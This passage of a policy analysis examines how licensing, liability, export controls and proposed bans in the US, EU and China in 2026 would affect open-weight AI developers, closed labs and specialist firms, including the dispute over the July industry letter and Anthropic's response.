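The lab loses more money, but it can wait more easily because its older models still bring in revenue. The start-up's $120 million is not all wasted, since its staff can work on the next model in the meantime. Even so, waiting costs far more than any likely fee for the tests.

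The decision itself may matter more than the delay. The July FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A regulator using that standard would approve a model if:

B > p × h × T

Here B is the expected benefit, p is the probability that the model is dangerous, h is the harm a dangerous model would do each day, and T is the number of days until someone could stop it. If B is $90 million and h is $25 million, the regulator could accept a p of up to 12 percent when the lab could withdraw a dangerous model after 30 days. The limit would be about 0.5 percent if copies of the start-up's model would stay in use for two years.

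The start-up therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety for an equally capable model, even though the regulator applies the same standard to both. It could argue that open weights bring larger benefits because specialists and researchers can build on them. But to get the same limit as the lab, it would have to show benefits about 24 times as large. The difference disappears if both models are clearly safe, or if an equally dangerous open model is already available and the regulator may take that into account.

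If the start-up were refused approval to release the weights, it might still survive by keeping them private and selling access to the model. It would then be a small closed lab competing with much larger ones, and specialists would lose a model they could have adapted.

An authority could reduce some of these differences without lowering its standard by publishing its tests in advance, promising a decision by a fixed date, and letting developers apply before they finish training. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that criticised SB 53 as too weak, wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for stopping a deployment in the most serious cases. Predictability would help a start-up more than a lab, because a start-up has less money to support itself while it waits.

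### Who pays when a modified model causes harm

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Critics say this would include versions fine-tuned by others, but that depends on whether a modified model still counts as the original developer's. The rule's reach also depends on what counts as "unintended". If a criminal strips a model of its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the attack is intended, at least by the criminal. If a specialist's coding agent deletes a customer's files by mistake, the action is unintended, and the customer might sue both the specialist and the developer whose weights the agent runs on.

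Suppose people run 1,000 modified versions of an open model, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of an accident that costs $5 million. If the original developer were liable for all of them, it could expect to pay $5 million a year. A closed lab could add its share of these costs to the price per token and close the accounts of careless customers. An open developer charges nothing for downloads and does not know who runs the modified versions.

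How much this matters depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so one that filtered its training data and tested for misuse has a defence. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators takes the negligence approach, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The July FRONTIER Act relies on government penalties and, according to its summary, creates no right for third parties to sue, though it leaves generally applicable laws in place.

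In some respects, unlimited liability weighs less heavily on small firms than on large ones, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected harm of $1 million a year. Amazon could pay the whole sum, so its expected liability is $1 million a year. A start-up with $200 million left would go bankrupt after paying a fifth of the damage, so its expected liability is only $200,000 a year. The start-up therefore has a weaker reason to be careful, and the victims may never receive the other $800 million.

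The first open-weight developers to withdraw might therefore be rich companies such as Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which have the most to lose and earn little directly from their free models. If the law also required insurance, it would be harder on start-ups, because they would have to pay for the full risk in advance. An insurer would probably charge more for a model that nobody can recall after release.

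### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable, even if they were careful, when a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. Companies cannot use contracts to avoid this liability to the people they harm. The Directive does not cover companies' business losses, so it would exclude much of the damage from a large cyberattack.

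The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion protects universities and volunteer groups that publish models. It is much less certain to protect a company that releases weights for free to attract customers for its cloud services or chips. A model published without its training data and code also may not qualify as open-source software. The exclusion is therefore unlikely to cover most of the leading open-weight developers.

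When the exemption for non-commercial open-source software applies, a specialist that builds an open model into its product is liable for defects in the model, and the model's developers are not. If the specialist builds on a defective commercial model instead, an injured person can also claim against that model's developer. A free model may therefore be more expensive for the specialist to insure than a paid one.

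The European Commission planned to fill gaps in the Directive with a separate AI Liability Directive, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses those gaps, the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI product, and the case for trying again to pass EU liability rules. Until the EU does, claims outside the Directive depend on each member state's national law. A large lab can hire lawyers in every member state more easily than a specialist company can.

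### Safe harbours for open weights

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The Manhattan Institute has proposed one for open weights. The main problem with liability for modified models is that it holds the original developers responsible for choices they did not make and cannot see. A safe harbour would address this problem. It would also encourage the specialists who modify models to take care, since they know what they changed and can test the result.

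One objection to a safe harbour is that victims might have nobody to sue, because the person who modified the model may be anonymous, abroad or bankrupt. Another is that it could weaken the original developer's incentive to use safeguards that only the developer can provide, such as filtering the pretraining data. The Institute for Security and Technology believes that liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, is what would give consequences to a developer's other obligations. It adds that the blueprint it reviewed states this only as a principle and leaves the workable standard for later.

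A conditional safe harbour would partly answer both objections. The developer could qualify by filtering its training data, running a worst-case test before release and publishing the results. This would cost perhaps $1.2 million for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a modest amount compared with the open-ended risk it would remove. Lawmakers could add a compensation fund, financed by all large developers, for victims who cannot recover damages from whoever modified the model.

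Closed labs could reasonably object to a safe harbour that covers only open-weight developers. If a hospital's supplier fine-tunes a closed model badly, the lab may know as little about the clinical data as an open developer would. A fairer rule would protect any developer from liability for faults that a customer introduced and the developer could not practically have detected. Open developers would still benefit more often, because they see less of how customers modify and use their models.

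### Free speech and licences for weights

Opponents of licensing also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about computer code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

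That protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed, the government had to meet a less demanding test. Weights seem further from speech than source code, because they are billions of numbers that no programmer can read as an explanation of anything, and people download them mainly to run them. But researchers also study weights to learn how models work, and a court might find that enough to give publication some protection.

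The argument is stronger against a licence than against a penalty after the fact, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court film censorship case, requires the censor to justify any restraint, keep it brief and allow prompt review by a court. The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act come fairly close to this standard, because they have time limits, provide for hearings and place the burden of proof on the Secretary. Anthropic's draft goes further by requiring a judge's decision before the government can stop anything. An open-ended approval process like the one Hashim and colleagues describe in the MONITOR Act would be more vulnerable to challenge unless it included similar protections.

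If courts struck down licensing requirements for published weights, closed labs might not benefit. Selling access to a service looks more like ordinary commerce than publication, so a closed lab might still need approval for a model that an open developer could release without it. Congress would then probably rely more on liability for open models, and open developers would have to decide whether they could afford to pay damages if they published.

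## Chinese open-weight models and the 2026 lobbying dispute

If licensing or liability led American companies to stop publishing weights, specialist firms could download Chinese models instead. Economists call it leakage when a rule reduces an activity in one country but some of it moves to a country where the rule does not apply. The term comes from climate policy, where a carbon tax can drive factories abroad without cutting global emissions. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese models, and AI companies argued over who would benefit.

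### How leakage works

Suppose 1,000 specialist firms build on an American open-weight model, and a new law leads its developer to stop publishing. Of these firms, 700 switch to a Chinese open model, 250 buy access to a closed model and 50 give up. The leakage rate is 70 percent, and the effect on risk is:

change in risk = 700 × F + 250 × C − 1,000 × A

A, F and C are the average risks from a firm that uses the American open model, the foreign open model and the closed model, respectively. If F equals A and C is half of A, risk falls by 17.5 percent. If F is a quarter higher than A, perhaps because the Chinese developer tested less, risk does not fall. The American developer loses every customer in both cases.

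Deliberate misuse is different because an attacker needs only one capable model. Amazon's Ergo was 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's composite measure in early December, so withdrawing Ergo would hardly limit what an attacker could do. If Ergo were 50 points ahead, withdrawing it would remove abilities that no other open model had. Leakage is therefore a strong objection to restricting American open developers while they trail Chinese ones, but it would be much weaker if they took the lead.

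It also matters whether a law covers foreign developers. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). If Moonshot trained it on as much text as Z.ai used for GLM-5, pretraining took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold but less than a fifth of the American states' threshold. The EU could then impose its heaviest duties on Moonshot, while California could impose none. California's duties are light enough that few specialists would switch models because of them, but a strict American law with the same threshold could cause substantial leakage.

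### Who has to obey the rule

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Its first example is a closed-model case. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The letter was enough because Anthropic controlled the service, whereas a similar letter to Moonshot would not affect downloaded copies of Kimi K3.

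Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was to take effect. Officials who want to restrict a Chinese open model therefore have to pressure the companies that host or use it.

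Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers differ according to who has to obey:

| Who must obey | Possible rule | Who could still use a Chinese model | Likely effect on competition |
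|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pass tests or get a licence before release | Everyone, if the foreign developer ignores the rule | Chinese open developers gain customers from American ones |
| Hosting site | Remove listed models | Anyone with a copy or access to a foreign site | American open developers gain some customers |
| Cloud provider | Stop running listed models, or accept liability for them | Firms with their own chips or a foreign cloud | Closed labs and American open developers gain; small hosts lose |
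| Business user | Stop using listed models | Criminals, and companies in other countries | Closed labs and American open developers gain; American specialists pay more |

Commentators disagree about how well such rules would work. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that attackers would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that an American ban can cover all of these.

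Which of them is right depends largely on the size of the model. Kimi K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even after compression to four bits per parameter, so a user would need at least eighteen Nvidia H100 chips just to hold them. Renting those chips costs about $36 an hour at $2 each, but someone who could not rent them would have to buy them. With the same compression, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would take up 13.5 gigabytes and run on a good home computer. Alibaba also publishes it on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site where an American rule would be hard to enforce. A rule for cloud providers could therefore hinder misuse of the largest models, which are also the most capable, but not of small ones, and some users would evade it through foreign clouds and stolen accounts.

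A rule for business users has the weakest safety case, because attackers would ignore it and law-abiding specialists would bear the cost. Switching to a closed model could more than triple what an American firm pays per task, while a Canadian competitor could keep using the Chinese one. The American firm could reduce this disadvantage by moving to Ergo, if Ergo were good enough for its customers.

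### China's own rules on open models

American specialists can use Chinese weights only while Beijing lets Chinese companies publish them. Since 2023, interim measures described by Lawfare have required companies to register with the authorities any generative AI services for the Chinese public. These rules are particularly strict about political content but mainly affect services inside China. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could have stopped any release it disliked and evidently did not consider the risk from Kimi K3 unacceptable.

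Beijing has economic reasons to tolerate open models. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Published weights let developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to those models. The companies also need foreign customers' trust. A director at Z.ai said that without open models the company could not enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API" (the interface through which customers use a model on the developer's servers). But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max.

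Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter controls for more capable models. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let companies publish ordinary models after filing with a regulator, but would require security assessments and export controls for frontier models. Technology vital to national security would generally not be published. By early July, the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

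On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would have to register before exporting any of them. It could not export a large model trained on "core data", China's category for its most sensitive information, and would face restrictions on exporting a model of any size trained on "important data". Comments closed on 15 November. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster wrote that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already obtained rights to publish models and license them abroad, as reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

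Under the proposal, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains, but the controls would cover transferring a model or running it on servers overseas. This would be a problem for a specialist that wants its own copy. If Beijing refused to register a new model, the lab could still sell access abroad and set the price itself, as Anthropic does. The specialist could keep its copy of the old model but could not get a copy of the new one.

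Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but wants everyone to know it can. A US law that drove out domestic open developers could therefore leave specialists dependent on weights that a foreign government may withhold.

### Washington considers restrictions

Parts of the Trump administration tried to restrict Chinese models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Security officials considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order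 that would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Amazon could probably have taken on that liability, but a small host might not have found an insurer. Officials who wanted to protect innovation from regulation stopped all these efforts, but some of them had left by July 2026.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Dean Ball, who had once warned that SB 1047 would outlaw open models and now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model.

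On 19 July David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning companies that copied American models through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. He also defended open models and ordinary distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

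The accusation against Moonshot may be wrong. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, writes that several people he consulted could not see how Moonshot had done what it was accused of, since Fable 5 had been available only briefly and was switched off for part of that time. The security argument also weakened on 23 July, when American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models.

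Even so, Uren (2026) wrote on 24 July in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Senior officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After technology companies protested, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

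In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for examining frontier models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models after release, and that separate talks about American use of Chinese models were continuing.

Companies may drop Chinese models even without a ban. One of Axios's sources expects a "slower and more durable" approach using procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure. Cursor, for example, is considering dropping Chinese models although no law requires it to.

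### The industry letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 32 companies and industry organisations published an open letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues on economic grounds that start-ups, universities and established businesses can build on open weights without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. It also argues that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models, and that they let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

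The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix faults in open models, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask for cheaper computing for start-ups and researchers, shared training data and tests, and targeted measures against unlawful copying that do not restrict ordinary distillation.

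The economic arguments are stronger than the safety ones. OpenRouter's figures show that customers already use open models heavily, and in Tsoy's model even buyers of closed models gain from having an alternative. On safety, the signatories cite no evidence that access to open weights helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders do use open models, and Hugging Face says these can outperform commercial ones at cyber defence, according to The Decoder. But Project Glasswing's partners made their discoveries with a closed model that attackers did not yet have.

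Many signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, while Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks rent out computing power. Most of what customers spend on an open model goes to chipmakers and computing providers like these. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish weights, and EdgeRunner adapts open models for soldiers. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power.

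OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among the signatories on Saturday 25 July, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google had joined by Monday. There were 77 signatories by then, as PPC Land reports, and more than 270 by 3 August.

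We can infer little about OpenAI's lobbying from its signature. Just before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. A company can hold that view and sign the letter, because the signatories oppose premature restrictions but don't specify when restrictions would be timely.

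### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights, and the worst case may be a model it trains in secret. His second fear is misuse and badly aligned models. He thinks open models may be riskier here because developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He accepts that the ban would protect American AI companies from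 competition but says this was never his goal.

He proposes three measures instead:

- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop smuggling;
- act against industrial-scale distillation;
- require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders most. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wants tests to settle such questions.

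Masnick replies that Anthropic opposes a ban but wants to ban everything that makes open models good. The three measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, so stopping it should widen the gap. But the chip controls would hurt ByteDance's closed models as much as Moonshot's open ones, and American open developers such as Amazon and Reflection would gain from weaker Chinese competition. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the campaign for the letter, would lose chip sales.

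The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that AI companies sued over training on pirated books are poorly placed to complain when others train on their models' answers. It also argues that keeping AI from the wrong state may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument. The second point is a fair criticism of the chip and distillation measures, which are mainly about national power, but it does not apply to the tests, which Amodei would require for both American and Chinese models.

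### Alternatives to a ban

An article from the Brookings Institution argues that bans reduce the pressure to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says led to higher prices. The comparison is imperfect because people could still download banned models, which would make a ban less effective than a tariff on cars.

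Just Security's article against a ban proposes allowing any model into the American market if it passes tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. This rule would treat American and Chinese open developers equally and so remove one cause of leakage. However, someone would have to submit each model for testing, and Moonshot might not do so for a model it gives away. If a cloud company paid for the tests, its competitors could host the same model without sharing the cost. Lawmakers could avoid this by charging all hosts a fee or by having a government centre do the testing.

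The United States could instead give specialists a better domestic model. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the country should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Subsidies would cost taxpayers money and would not stop attackers from using Chinese models, but a specialist that switched from a Chinese model to a safer American one would reduce risk without losing control of its weights.

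### Are incumbent labs trying to shut out open rivals?

Sacks and others accuse the closed labs of regulatory capture, or turning regulation to their own advantage. The accusation is right only if the rules burden open rivals more than closed labs, the closed labs know this, they lobby for the rules anyway, and the rules are not sufficiently justified on other grounds.

The extra burden on open-weight developers would depend on the rule. A ban on Chinese models would remove competitors. An approval process would require much stronger evidence from open developers, because no one can recall a model once its weights are released. But the transparency laws in California and New York apply to few open developers, and the harshest federal measure of 2026, the June order against Anthropic, targeted a closed lab. According to The Next Web, that order was the first export control on specific AI models.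 The voluntary federal review apparently excludes open-weight models.

The labs almost certainly know about these differences. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American companies. He also explains why safeguards are harder to apply to open models, so he presumably expects some of them to have more trouble passing a safety test. But a company can know that a rule would help it and still support the rule for other reasons. Nvidia also knows that free models help it sell chips, and its arguments for open weights may still be sincere.

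Accounts of the lobbying differ. One anonymous source told Axios that leading labs "or their allies" brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei denies ever seeking a ban on open weights, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models. These accounts could all be true, because the proposals for bans may have come from the labs' allies, Brockman spoke only for himself, and a company can seek sanctions on Moonshot without wanting to ban open weights.

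The labs' record on other bills does not fit a joint campaign for strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks only after legislators had weakened it. In July 2026 Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision. Anthropic's federal draft would require the government to persuade a court before it could stop a release, which a lab that wanted regulators to block its rivals would be unlikely to propose.

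Capture could still take a subtler form, in which an incumbent might prefer a law that it can tolerate but whose fixed costs burden smaller firms more. Anthropic's draft partly fits this description because its compute threshold is low.

A self-interested lobbyist may still be asking for a good rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances between people who profit from a rule and people who support it on moral grounds. The title refers to the smugglers and preachers who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The smugglers' profits did not prove the preachers wrong. Likewise, a rule that benefits the companies lobbying for it has to be judged on its merits.

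Many supporters of safety testing have no model to sell. Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Future Society have both argued for stricter rules. According to Cheung and Wang, Huang Li, a scholar in China, wants to bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. That rule would burden Chinese developers, and Huang has no obvious reason to protect Anthropic's revenue. This support makes it hard to dismiss safety testing as an invention of the closed labs, though it doesn't prove that testing is worth its cost.

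A ban on business use of Chinese models is much harder to defend on safety grounds than testing is, and Amodei has made one of the best arguments against it. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore more convincing for the ban, which Anthropic says it does not want, than for the testing it says it does want.

The way a lab designs a testing law would be better evidence of its intentions than its statements. In July Amodei praised proposals that would "entirely" exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But Anthropic's draft bill, which it has promised to revise, would have covered start-ups trying to match the best Chinese open models. Anthropic would give up little by accepting a higher threshold or tests designed for models that anyone can modify, and either change would make what Amodei said in July believable.
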